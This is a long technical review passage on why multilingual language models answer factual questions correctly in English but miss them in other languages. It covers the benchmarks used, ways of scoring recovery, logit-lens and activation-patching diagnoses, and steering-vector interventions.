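# Recovering facts a multilingual language model gives in English but misses in other languages

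## What does it mean for a model to know a fact in English and miss it in another language?

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained on text in many languages. It answers a question by predicting, piece by piece, the text that should follow. Such models often answer a factual question correctly in English but get it wrong in another language, a problem usually called cross-lingual factual inconsistency. For example, Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, answers Ottawa when asked in English for the capital of Canada, but 多伦多 (Toronto) when asked in Chinese. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) opens with this example.

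To recover the missing answers, some researchers copy internal vectors from an English run of the model into a run in another language, or push the model's internal state in a chosen direction. Others correct a single late step of the computation, translate the question first, or train the model further. To judge any of these methods, we have to define exactly what was missing and decide how to count what the method recovers.

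A fact here is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa). The question gives the subject and relation, and the model must supply the object. The query language is the non-English language in which the question is asked. A fact is English-accessible if the model answers correctly in English, regardless of its answers in other languages. This definition of "knowing" considers only the model's outputs, so a lucky guess in English counts as knowledge unless further checks show that it was a guess.

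### From question to answer inside the model

Explanations for a miss differ on where in the network the failure occurs, so it helps to know how these models process text. They are transformers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common English word is usually one token, but a name in Chinese or Japanese may take several. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of thousands of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest Llama 2 model.

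Each token position has a running vector of its own, the residual stream. A layer does not overwrite this vector. It adds to it, and two components do the adding:

new stream = old stream + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention block carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so the last position of a question can reflect the word "Canada" several tokens back. The feed-forward block works on each position separately, and many researchers look there for stored facts. After the top layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a vector for every token in its vocabulary, turns the resulting scores into probabilities and outputs one token, usually the most likely one. It then appends that token to the text and runs again, so a long name takes several runs.

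What the network has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine what each block adds, with no part set aside by design for Canadian geography or for Chinese. Because every layer adds to the same vector, researchers can read that vector at a middle layer. With a method called the logit lens, they treat the middle layer's vector as if it were the final one and check which word it favours. In the Canada example, Wang and colleagues found that the middle layers favour "Ottawa", in English, even though the question is in Chinese and the model's output is Toronto.

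### Three explanations of a miss

Perhaps the model learned the fact only in a form tied to English wording. For example, it may have learned to follow English text about Canada's capital with "Ottawa", in a way that a question in Chinese doesn't trigger. In *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) gave models further training on question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, in English only, so the models couldn't have learned the facts from another language. Afterwards the models answered best in English. The test questions were paraphrases, so the models had learned more than exact sentences. This result is consistent with the facts being tied to English but doesn't prove it, because a model that had stored them in a more general form and failed to retrieve them from other languages would behave the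 same way.

The second explanation is that the weights hold the fact in a usable form, but the model fails to retrieve it when asked in another language. The best behavioural evidence comes from *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions whose answers have a Wikipedia article in only one of twelve languages. Its transfer score is the percentage of questions answered correctly in that source language that the model also answers correctly in another. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 62.3%. A general instruction to use knowledge from other languages raised the score only to 64.4%. Naming the source language raised it to 70.0%, and adding the article's title raised it to 75.8%. The title may hint at the answer, but the name of the language gives almost no information about it, so the model held at least some of the missing facts in a usable form.

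Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) provide a second piece of evidence of this kind in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same benchmark with and without "thinking" (intermediate reasoning that the model writes before it answers). With thinking on, accuracy on questions asked outside their source language rose from 29.4% to 44.5%. Accuracy in the source language rose about half as much, from roughly 43% to 51%. Switching on thinking adds no new facts to a model. Bajpai and colleagues also checked whether the model was translating whole prompts into English before answering, and did not see it doing so.

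The Canada example suggests the third explanation, that the model retrieves the right answer but loses it when the late layers convert it into a word of the query language. Wang and colleagues show the same thing in Spanish. When asked for the capital of the Netherlands, Llama 2 has Amsterdam in its middle layers but answers "La Haya" (The Hague). However, a word that the logit lens finds in a middle layer is not necessarily one the model was about to use.

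The English-bound and retrieval explanations are not sharply distinct. If only English questions ever bring a fact out, it is hard to say what it means to store it "in general form". The workable difference is whether the Japanese name for Canada leads to the same internal representation as the English name, and whether the capital is linked to that representation or to the English word. The answer could well vary from fact to fact within one model. It also affects which remedy should work. The model should recover an English-bound fact only if it is given some English or new training. Repairing the last layers should help only with answers that had already reached them.

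### How large the gap is

*X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of factual recall across 23 languages, using fill-in-the-blank sentences and three multilingual models that are tiny by present standards. Accuracy stayed below 15% even in English and Spanish, and below 5% in some languages with little text online, such as Marathi and Yoruba. Of the facts the models did recall, they gave almost half in only one language. *Multilingual LAMA* (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze) followed in 2021. The figures in both papers are now out of date, and both benchmarks share a weakness that Goldman and colleagues point out. Benchmarks of this sort translate a set of facts from English, and some of those facts are famous everywhere. A model may have learned a fact about Paris separately in each of ten languages, so ten correct answers do not show that it transferred the fact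 from one language to another.

ECLeKTic avoids this problem by using topics that have a Wikipedia article in only one language. The benchmark has 384 questions, and human annotators checked both the questions and their translations into the other eleven languages. A typical question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer is Tobias Meister, who had an article only on the German Wikipedia. The benchmark relies on the assumption that a topic without an article in a language is also rare in the model's training text in that language. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check it. In early 2025 the best transfer scores were 67.0% for GPT-4o and 65.0% for Gemini 2.0 Pro, while four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters scored between 17% and 40%. In April, *ECLeKTic*, a Google Research post by Goldman and Shaham (2025), reported a score of 77.0% for the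 newer Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Bajpai and colleagues ran twenty models on the same questions in 2026. Five of them show how much depends on the choice of measure:

| Model | Accuracy outside the source language | Gap to source language (points) | Transfer score | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5% | 8.0 | 78.0% | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2% | 10.3 | 67.0% | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.4% | 2.4 | 61.0% | 82.2 |
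| Gemma 4 31B | 22.6% | 5.5 | 55.3% | 68.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4.6% | 0.8 | 32.1% | 48.2 |

The smallest of the five models has the smallest raw gap, but only because it knows almost nothing in any language. The transfer score has a subtler fault. It rises when a model becomes more certain of its facts in the source language, even if transfer hasn't changed. Bajpai and colleagues therefore propose the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score. They ask the model each question ten times in each language, record how often it succeeds, and fit a straight line through the origin that predicts success in other languages from success in the source language. The score is the slope times 100, and 100 means parity. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, the transfer score rose from 66 to 78 but the HAT score rose only from 81.7 to 84.6, so most of the apparent progress came from knowing more in the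 source language.

ECLeKTic is deliberately hard, and English is the source language for only 39 of its questions. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct figure for English. It pairs more than 220,000 multiple-choice exam questions in 91 languages with English translations. Of the questions about particular regions that each model answered correctly in English, Gemini 3.5 Flash got 9.3% wrong in the original language, GPT-5.5 10.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 14.3%. For open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the share ranged from 18.6% (Gemma 4 31B) to 57.5% (Llama 3.1 8B). The problem is smaller in the strongest models but still present, even though they do better overall in the original language than in English.

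The same calculation on questions with no regional content, such as mathematics and physics, gives nearly the same shares, differing by at most 5.8 percentage points. This suggests that many misses come from difficulty with the language itself, with the model interpreting the question too poorly to use any knowledge it has.

Individual language pairs can differ widely from the averages. On ECLeKTic, Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred every fact it knew in German to Indonesian, but only 23.5% of the facts it knew in Portuguese to Japanese. A shared script seems to matter more than a shared language family. *LiveCLKTBench* (2026) also reports that transfer depends strongly on the distance between languages and is often better in one direction than in the other. Increasing model size does not clearly solve the problem. In the Qwen 2.5 family, transfer scores levelled off at around 14 billion parameters,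 and Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that larger open-weight models have a smaller gap between English and the original language.

### Measuring a recovery

All these figures describe models as they stand. An intervention calls for a comparison of the same facts before and after. Let E be the number of facts right in English, Q the number right in the query language beforehand, and Q′ the number right in the query language afterwards. Let M be the number right in English and wrong in the query language at the start. Of these M facts, R become right. Of the Q facts that were already right, B become wrong. Then:

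recovery rate = R / M

breakage rate = B / Q

gap closed = (Q′ − Q) / (E − Q)

Take an invented model and 100 facts. It is right on 70 in English and on 40 in Japanese, with 35 right in both. That leaves 35 facts that it gets right in English only, 5 in Japanese only and 25 in neither. After some intervention, Japanese looks like this:

| Before the intervention | Facts | Right in Japanese afterwards |
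|---|---|---|
| Right in Japanese (35 of them also in English) | 40 | 36 |
| Right in English only | 35 | 18 |
| Wrong in both | 25 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 55 |

The recovery rate is 18/35, or 51%, and the breakage rate is 4/40, or 10%. Accuracy in Japanese rose from 40 to 55, compared with 70 in English, so the gap closed is 15/30, or 50%.

Recovery and gap closed are almost equal here by coincidence. Gap closed counts recovered and newly learned facts alike, so an intervention that only taught the model 15 of the 25 facts it had wrong in both languages would also close 50% of the gap, with a recovery rate of zero. Gap closed is also unreliable when the starting gap is small, and meaningless when a model does better in the query language than in English, as the strongest models do on INCLUDE-2.0. The recovery rate still works in that case, because the model still gets some facts right only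 in English.

The recovery rate also has a serious weakness, because chance alone can make it high. Bajpai and colleagues consider a model with no language gap. It answers each question correctly with some probability s, which is the same in English and Japanese, and s is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. They show that its transfer score would be only 2/3, since the average of s² divided by the average of s is (1/3)/(1/2). A third of the facts the model got right in English would therefore appear to be missing in Japanese, purely by chance.

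The same arithmetic applies to interventions. If an experimenter takes this model's English-only facts and only asks the Japanese questions again, the share now answered correctly is the average of s²(1 − s) divided by the average of s(1 − s), or (1/12)/(1/6). The recovery rate is therefore 50% without any intervention. Breakage would be 33% and overall accuracy would not change, which shows that the model had not improved. In the invented Japanese example, a recovery rate of 51% would not be evidence of an effect on its own, but breakage of 10% and a gain of 15 facts make it unlikely that the intervention merely reshuffled the answers. Always taking the model's most likely answer removes the randomness of sampling, but a small change to the prompt or the internal state can still make a borderline answer right or wrong. A recovery rate is therefore most informative when compared with the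 rate from an equally large but meaningless change.

### How scoring can mislead

All three measures depend on telling right answers from wrong ones, which is harder than it sounds across languages. Research on the internals of models often checks only the first token of the answer, which can miss errors. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the model BLOOM is asked in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, and it answers 南美洲 (South America) instead of 南极洲 (Antarctica). The two names share their first token, so a first-token score counts the answer as correct. The size of this error varies by language because the tokenizer splits names into smaller pieces in some languages than in others. The error matters especially for interventions on internal vectors, which may well produce the right first token without reliably producing the rest of the name. Wang and colleagues therefore score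 the whole answer.

Strict matching of whole answers can err in the other direction. Jiang and colleagues required the object to appear in the correct grammatical form, so a model that names the right Russian city in the wrong case gets no credit. This problem rarely arises in English. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) shows how large such effects can be, on a benchmark of school mathematics rather than facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro originally scored 97.6% in English and 82.4% in French. Correcting the translations and using a better rule for picking the answer out of the text raised the scores to 99.6% and 98.8%, which removed nearly all of the gap.

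Multiple choice avoids the matching problem but introduces guessing. A model that guessed at random among four options, independently in each language, would be right in English and wrong in the other language on about 19% of questions (0.25 × 0.75). On the regional questions in INCLUDE-2.0, the four Tiny Aya models, small multilingual models from Cohere, answer 20% to 21% of questions correctly only in English, with overall accuracies between 33% and 42%. For weaker models, much of what looks like knowledge available only in English may therefore be guesswork, and the 57.5% for Llama 3.1 8B probably overstates how much there is to recover.

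Mixing languages among the answer options also distorts scores. Chua and colleagues translated only the correct option of English questions into another language, and accuracy fell further than in any of their other mixed formats. When they translated one wrong option instead, accuracy rose above the all-English level. In both cases, the models avoided the translated option regardless of its content. A test that mixes languages this way measures that bias as well as knowledge, and an intervention could raise the score by reducing only the bias.

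Some studies score consistency, meaning how often a model gives the same answer in two languages. A model that wrongly answers Toronto in both English and Chinese is perfectly consistent, so Wang and colleagues count only the correct answers that two languages share. Consistency can also mislead when the intervention being tested works by making a run in another language resemble an English one. Suppose that in the invented example the intervention made the model repeat its English answer to every Japanese question. Agreement, the recovery rate and the gap closed would all be 100%. But the model would also give its 30 wrong English answers in Japanese, including on the 5 facts it used to get right there. Of the three measures, only the breakage rate, at 5/40 or 12.5%, would reflect this loss.

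## At what point inside the model is the fact lost?

If a model answers Ottawa in English and Toronto in Chinese, the two runs must diverge somewhere between the first layer and the last, and where they diverge affects the choice of remedy. Researchers look for this point by reading the residual stream at different layers, or by replacing part of it and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Reading the layers one by one

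The logit lens applies the model's usual last step to a vector from an earlier layer. As a formula, that step is:

probabilities = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the vector at the final position, norm rescales it, W is a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Researchers often report a word's rank, which is its place when all tokens are sorted by score, with 0 at the top.

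When the model is asked the Canada question in Chinese, 加拿大的首都在哪里？答案是： ("What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:"), its answer comes from the vector at the final colon. Wang and colleagues describe how the vector at that position changes in Llama 2, averaging over correctly answered questions in twelve languages. In the first layers, the right answer ranks far down the list. Around layer 9, the vector begins to reflect the kind of fact the question asks for. The vectors for questions about capitals are still similar across countries and languages, but they now differ from those for questions about official languages. From about layer 12, the right answer rises in English and in the query language together. Around layer 28, the English word falls back while the word in the query language continues to the top. The Canada run goes wrong only in this last stage, when 多伦多 (Toronto) overtakes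 "Ottawa".

This is only partly a record of the model thinking in English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) applied the lens to four larger models as they wrote sentences in other languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while grammatical words such as "the" mostly did not. The share of words that passed through English also varied by model. In Mandarin, it was 71% for Gemma 2 27B and 41% for Aya 23 35B. Words with the same spelling in both languages, such as "water" in English and Dutch, can't be assigned to either.

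*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applies the lens to Japanese and treats the readings as suggestive rather than causal evidence, because later layers may not use a word that the lens finds. A missing word doesn't prove that the fact is missing either, because the vector may hold the fact in a form that W doesn't map to the expected token.

### Copying a vector from one run into another

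Activation patching tests causes directly. For the Canada question, a researcher would run the English question and save the vector at the final colon after, say, layer 20. They would then run the Chinese question up to the same layer, replace its vector at the colon with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish. Those layers can still read from the earlier positions, which hold the Chinese text. If the output changes from Toronto to Ottawa, something in the copied vector caused the change. Repeating this at every layer shows where the swap begins to work.

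What a successful swap shows depends on the layer. At the last layer, the copied vector already encodes the English answer, so the Chinese run will output "Ottawa" even if the failure happened elsewhere. Swaps in the middle layers are more informative, especially when they produce a mixture of the two prompts. A swap that changes nothing is harder to interpret. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) cautions that its own patches at the final position may miss information that sits at other positions or requires changes at several layers at once.

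Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) used such mixtures in their experiments for *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* They always took the vector at the last token of an English prompt and inserted it at the same layer of another run. Two of their models, XGLM and EuroLLM, are decoder-only like Llama, so a single stack of layers reads the question and writes the answer. The third, mT5, has one stack for reading (the encoder) and another for writing (the decoder). The table shows an example of each of the three pairings they tried and the revealing answer that a swap in the right layers can produce.

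| Vector copied from | Inserted into | Revealing answer | What the vector already held |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | Berlin | The relation, but not the object |
| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es ("The capital of Germany is") | Berlin, in English | The relation and the output language |
| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es ("The official language of France is") | París, in Spanish | The relation, but not the output language |

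In the first pairing, the model combines "capital of" from the copied vector with "Germany" from the prompt that received it. So by the middle layers, the last position holds the relation to look up, but the model has not yet retrieved the answer. The second pairing shows that this works across languages. With a vector built from English text, the model can retrieve the right object for "Alemania", which it could hardly do if it represented the geography of Germany and France separately for each language. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model represents subjects and relations in a largely language-independent way, but extracts the object in a language-specific way.

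In the third pairing, XGLM and EuroLLM often answered "París", taking the relation from English and the language from Spanish, so in these models the relation reaches the last position before the output language does. mT5 rarely gave such answers. Its relation and language information arrive at about the same layers, roughly 15 to 20 of the decoder's 24, and Fierro and colleagues could not separate them. They note that an earlier patching study of translation found that the output language was determined first, so the order may also depend on the task.

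These findings all describe successful recall, because Fierro and colleagues kept only facts that a model already answered correctly in the language being tested. EuroLLM had 2,332 such facts in English and 1,790 in Arabic but only 42 in Japanese, so they dropped Japanese, along with Hebrew and Persian, from its analysis. The study therefore provides the least evidence on the languages where recall fails most often. It shows that successful recall in different languages uses some of the same mechanisms, so patching might conceivably recover a missed fact, but the study didn't test this. The closest evidence is a side result from cases where the two prompts asked for the same relation. Inserting the English vector in the middle layers of the decoder-only models then did little harm to the right answer, and in some languages it raised that answer's probability, so the English version of the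 instruction sometimes worked better than the local one.

### Two diagnoses of the failures

There are two rival accounts of the failures, both based mainly on the logit lens. Wang and colleagues studied facts that Llama 2 7B and a small BLOOM model got right in English but wrong in other languages. On average, the right answer rises in the middle layers much as it does when the model answers correctly, but the wrong answer overtakes it in the last layers. For instance, when Llama 2 is asked in Chinese for the capital of West Germany, Bonn appears in the middle layers, but the model answers Berlin. On this account, the model retrieves the fact and loses it in the conversion step.

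The examples are convincing as individual cases, but the averages are weaker evidence because an average curve doesn't show how many failures follow it. If the right answer ranked first in the middle layers in half the runs and moderately low in the other half, the curve would still dip. The curves also leave out the English form of the wrong answer. If "Toronto" usually ranked close behind "Ottawa" in the middle layers, the model would have only weakly favoured the right answer before any conversion began. BLOOM adds little evidence because its middle layers favour a mixture of European languages, which makes its English readings less informative.

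In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B, a 28-layer model, on 477 facts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, for a total of 2,385 questions. It answered 508 correctly. They inspected layer 21 because, in successful runs, the English answer ranks first there on average. Of the 1,877 questions the model got wrong, the right English answer ranked first at that layer in 407 (21.7%) but not in the other 1,470 (78.3%). Lu and colleagues therefore attribute most errors to a failure to retrieve the fact, and only about a fifth to a failure to convert the English answer into the language of the question.

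They offer further evidence for each kind of failure. When asked to translate the English answer into the query language, the model succeeded 56.1% of the time, compared with 21.3% when it had to recall the fact. So for many questions it could produce the right word if asked for a translation. To study retrieval, they looked for the word that names the relation, such as "religion" in a question about Thailand's main religion. At layer 16, that word ranked first in 43.3% of English runs but only 32.7% of runs in other languages, so the gap begins before any answer has formed.

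### How much depends on the layer

The 78.3% is less solid than it looks. The appendix to *Paths Not Taken* gives the same count for every layer from 20 to 27, and the shares in this table follow from those counts:

| Layer read | Wrong answers with the right English answer on top | Share of the 1,877 wrong answers | Share of the 508 right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 225 | 12.0% | 54.9% |
| 21 | 407 | 21.7% | 75.8% |
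| 22 | 460 | 24.5% | 80.1% |
| 25 | 462 | 24.6% | 70.5% |
| 26 | 957 | 51.0% | 55.1% |
| 27 | 813 | 43.3% | 54.9% |

The share of errors attributed to the conversion step depends on the layer inspected, rising from an eighth at layer 20 to half at layer 26. At least 550 errors lack the English answer at layer 21 but have it at layer 26. Perhaps the model retrieves these facts too late, with too few layers left to convert them.

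The late figures also have problems. Tokenizers split words, so Lu and colleagues counted a match whenever the top token appeared anywhere inside the English answer, or the answer inside the token. Applied literally, this rule would match the single letter "a" to "Catholic". If the last layers tend to favour short fragments, some of the jump at layer 26 is spurious. The result at layer 27 is also odd. That is the last layer in a 28-layer model numbered from 0, so the lens reading there is the model's output. In up to 43% of the errors, then, the model seems to have begun its reply with something that matches the English answer.

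Some of these may be correct answers in the wrong language. *PolyFact* (2026), which studies training methods for cross-lingual recall, reports that this failure is common in languages that share the Latin script with English. In such cases the model has not lost the fact, though the user may well find the answer unhelpful.

The model answered 508 questions correctly, but for 123 of them, nearly a quarter, the English answer was not on top at layer 21. Its absence there therefore doesn't prove that the fact was out of reach. The reading is still informative. The model correctly answered 49% of the 792 questions with the English answer on top at layer 21, compared with 8% of the rest.

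### Why the two diagnoses disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies count different errors. Wang and colleagues looked only at facts the model got right in English, while Lu and colleagues included every wrong answer. Lu and colleagues' model was wrong on 39% of the test questions in English and 80% in the other languages, so roughly a quarter to a half of its errors in the other languages were on facts it also missed in English, depending on how far the two sets overlap. Among facts it got right in English, the share that reaches the middle layers could be well above 21.7%, but it can't be calculated from the published counts.

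The prompts also differ, which may matter more than either group allows. Wang and colleagues end every question with "The answer is:". Lu and colleagues use unfinished statements, such as 加拿大的官方语言是 ("The official language of Canada is"). In Chinese, a natural next word is 什么 ("what"), which turns the statement into a question. In runs that a later intervention corrected, Lu and colleagues often found "nonsensical" tokens such as "WHAT" at the top of the lens output. Those tokens make sense if the model was completing the statement as a question, in which case its recall of the fact had not failed. This is a conjecture, but it would help explain why accuracy was only 2.4% in Chinese and 6.5% in Japanese when it was 46.4% in French. It also fits Lu and colleagues' finding that five worked examples in the prompt greatly improved both the relation readings and the answers.

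Where the fact is lost differs by language. On the test questions, the English answer formed in 54% of the French runs, and 72% of those ended in a correct French answer. In Chinese, it formed in 18% of runs, and none of those ended in a correct answer. Chinese runs therefore fail both at forming the English answer and at turning it into a correct Chinese one, which a single percentage for all five languages hides. Both groups also built repairs for the step they blamed, and whether those repairs work is a separate test of the diagnoses.

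### Switching off the English recall heads

Lu and colleagues also ran a causal test of the retrieval account. Each attention block consists of parallel units called heads, and Llama 3.2 3B has 672 of them. For each relation, they used activation patching on correctly answered English questions to find the five heads that mattered most. They then disabled these heads while the model answered in other languages. Performance fell sharply where the model had been answering correctly, but almost nothing changed where it had been answering wrongly.

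The first half of this result convincingly shows that correct answers in Korean or Spanish depend on heads identified from English alone, which agrees with the shared machinery that Fierro and colleagues found. The second half is weaker because the breakdown by language covers only wrong answers for which no English answer had formed, so it is not surprising that the heads that normally help form one had little effect. The test confirms that these heads were inactive in the failed runs, but it can't show why. They may have received a garbled version of the question, or the model may have been doing something other than answering.

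The model may lose the fact because it fails to recognise the subject's name. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) places the loss very early, where the model has to connect a name in the query language to the English name for the same thing. Adding the English name to the prompt improved both accuracy and consistency. This fits a failure to recognise the name, although any English word in the prompt might also push the model towards English-style processing.

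### Patching English into failed runs

*Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly correcting failed answers by patching. The study gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice tasks in English and other languages, selected items that the model got right in English but wrong in the other language, and copied English vectors into the failed runs layer by layer. One task was Belebele, a reading test in which each question comes with a passage and four options. In Italian, the model failed 148 items that it got right in English. Inserting the English vector at layer 14, at the second-to-last token, corrected 68.9% of them.

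That figure is a recovery rate in the sense used here, and unlike most such figures, it has a control. Ravisankar and colleagues repeated the patch with vectors from unrelated English items that had the same correct letter. At the same layer, these corrected 27.7% of the failures, so about two-fifths of the apparent recovery did not depend on the item's content. The remaining 41.2 percentage points required the matching English item. When they patched the last token at the last layer, nearly 100% of the failures became correct, but only because the model was then outputting its English answer. They patched only the failures, so there is no breakage rate.

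They also compared the internal vectors of failed and successful items without altering them. Successful items were more closely aligned with their English versions in 30 of 33 combinations of language, task and measure, though only 8 of the differences were statistically significant. The patching result is better evidence that something goes wrong in the middle layers, because patching changes the outcome.

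These tasks, however, test reading comprehension rather than factual recall, because the passage supplies the information. The model also answers with a letter that is the same in every language, which removes the conversion step, so the experiment could not have found the late loss that Wang and colleagues describe, even if that loss were common. And since the vector was copied from an English run that the model had answered correctly, the patch may carry the answer with it.

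As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published the same experiment on failed factual questions with a recovery rate for each layer. Two studies from October come close in different ways.

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish on questions that chain two facts, such as what the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's home country is. They found a set of attention heads that matter for such chains in all five languages, then multiplied the output of those heads by up to two in runs that had failed. This corrected at most 51.7% of the questions that a model had right in English and wrong in the other language. They copied nothing from an English run, so the correct answers can't have been carried over from one. But they had kept only questions for which the model could already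 state both single facts in the query language, and they left the subject's name in English throughout. The method therefore repaired failures to combine two accessible facts, rather than failures to find a single fact.

The other study does copy vectors between runs, but it tests whether a model recognises that two names belong to the same person. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B pairs of names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym. When the question was in Marathi, the model accepted 35.1% of the true pairs with the names in Latin letters, but only 8.5% with the names in Devanagari, the script normally used for Marathi. They then inserted vectors from Latin-letter runs into the matching failed Devanagari runs, at both names and the question mark, in layers 12 to 17. This corrected 6 of 12 items with Marathi questions, 9 of 15 with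 Hindi questions and 17 of 24 with English questions. The model still rejected all the matched false pairs, so the patch didn't just make it accept every pair. The samples are small, so these correction rates are only rough estimates.

Gopal and colleagues also patched a Marathi run with vectors from an English question. When the names in the English question were in Latin letters, the model's score for "yes" over "no" rose by 6.26 points, about as much as when the vectors came from a Marathi question with Latin-letter names (5.97). When the names in the English question were in Devanagari, the score rose by only 0.11. The familiar spelling of the names helped, while the language of the question made almost no difference. This suggests that the fact is lost early, when the model has to recognise who or what the question is about.

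Even here, much of the missing information had survived to the output. Gopal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors to tell true pairs from false ones, and it did far better than the model's own answers. Adding one constant to the model's "yes" score closed 87% of that difference, so for most of these pairs the model had the evidence but its threshold for "yes" was too high.

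## How much is recovered by pushing the model's internal state toward English?

Patching a failed run requires the English run of the same question, and the copied vector may contain the answer. A steering vector avoids both problems because researchers build it once from other questions and add it to every new run. Lu and colleagues use such vectors to target single steps of recall, but most studies use them to shift the model's overall processing toward English or another language.

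### Building a steering vector

The clearest recipe comes from Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*. They take a set of questions that exist in both English and the query language, run the model on both versions, and save the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. At a chosen layer, the steering vector is the average difference:

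v = average of [h(English question) − h(query-language question)]

To steer a new question in the query language, they add this vector at the same layer, again at the last token:

new h = h + γ · v

The multiplier γ sets the strength of the push. A negative γ pushes the model away from English.

If the question in one pair is about the capital of Canada, both of its vectors should reflect Canada and capitals, so the subtraction removes most of that content. Averaging over many pairs removes more. The vector therefore can't contain the answer to a new question, but it can contain anything that differs consistently between the English runs and the others, including patterns unrelated to knowledge.

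### Results on multiple-choice tests

Lim and colleagues steered Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion. They evaluated the models on three multiple-choice tests: Belebele (reading comprehension, 122 languages), mMMLU (world knowledge and problem solving, 15 languages) and mHellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text, 10 languages). For each language and test, they built the vector from 50 randomly chosen questions and measured accuracy on the rest.

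Logit lens results motivated the push toward English. In the smallest Gemma model, accuracy in a language was lower the more the middle layers favoured answer options in that language over the same options in English, with a correlation of −0.9 across the languages of mMMLU. Languages with little training text could show this pattern for other reasons, so the steering experiment was needed to test whether pushing toward English improves accuracy.

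In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy rose as the multiplier γ grew, peaked when γ was between 2 and 3, and fell when γ was negative. Agreement with the English answers rose too. Pushing the middle layers worked best, and small models gained most. On Belebele, the largest gains went to low-accuracy languages written in the Latin script.

The gains on mMMLU were smaller. Lim and colleagues suggest that steering on this test would need a separate vector for each topic. Another possible explanation is that steering mainly helps the model understand the question. This would help more on Belebele, where the passage contains the answer, than on mMMLU, where the model often has to recall it.

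Lim and colleagues chart the gains in accuracy and in "positive transfer", the share of questions the model answers correctly in English that it also answers correctly in the query language. These charts don't give a recovery rate, because a rise in positive transfer reflects the facts recovered minus the facts broken. If steering recovers 30 facts and breaks 20 that were right in both languages, the share rises as much as if it recovers 10 and breaks none.

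The experiment also lacks a comparison with a random vector. The negative multiplier partly makes up for this, because it disturbs the model just as much in the opposite direction and lowers accuracy, so the gain depends on the direction of the push. But the direction that raises accuracy might have little to do with English. If a model tended to answer "A" when the question was in Yoruba but not when it was in English, the average difference between the runs would include a push away from "A". Adding that difference would raise accuracy without recovering any knowledge.

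### How far a letter bias can go

The later paper *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (Wang and Koehn, 2026) shows how large such an effect can be. Wang and Koehn steered Gemma 3 12B with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands. They ran the model on 500 sentences in many languages and, for each language, picked the three features whose activity differed most from the average of the other languages. They then turned these features back into a vector and added it at the last token, tuning the strength separately for each language.

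This pushes the model toward the query language, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues did, yet accuracy rose on all three main tests. On XCOPA, where the model picks the more likely of two causes or effects, it rose from 54.5% to 65.8%. It rose from 54.8% to 62.6% on PAWS-X, where the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and from 45.6% to 49.8% on XNLI, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another.

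None of these tests asks for stored facts, and there is a simpler explanation for the gains on XCOPA and PAWS-X. Wang and Koehn add the vector after the last layer, when only the final rescaling and the comparison with the vocabulary remain. The model then answers "A" or "B", whichever scores higher:

score(A) − score(B) = c · [(w_A − w_B) · h + α (w_A − w_B) · v]

Here w_A and w_B are the rows of the output matrix for the two letters (with the rescaling step's fixed weights included), α is the strength, and c is a positive number that the rescaling produces. Only the first term in the brackets depends on the question. The second is the same for every question in a given language, so steering favors one letter by a fixed amount. This can correct a bias toward "A" or "B", but it can't retrieve facts. A strong letter bias is plausible because the starting accuracies are only about five points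 above chance.

One of Wang and Koehn's controls is also uninformative. It multiplies the model's own vector by a constant at the same place. Accuracy did not change, which they take as evidence that the content of the push matters. But the rescaling step cancels any such multiplication, so this control could hardly have changed an answer. The argument about a head start does not apply to a push at an early layer, and on their XCOPA validation questions layer 6 worked about as well as the last one. Still, a method that can only adjust the balance between two letters gained 11 points, and gains on multiple-choice tests should be read with that in mind.

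### Steering on factual questions

Few steering studies test factual recall. *LangFIR* (2026), which also steers sparse-autoencoder features, scores only output language and translation quality. As of early December 2026, no sparse-feature study seems to report how many facts a model recovers across languages. The best available evidence comes from a learned map between languages and from a method that adjusts individual neurons.

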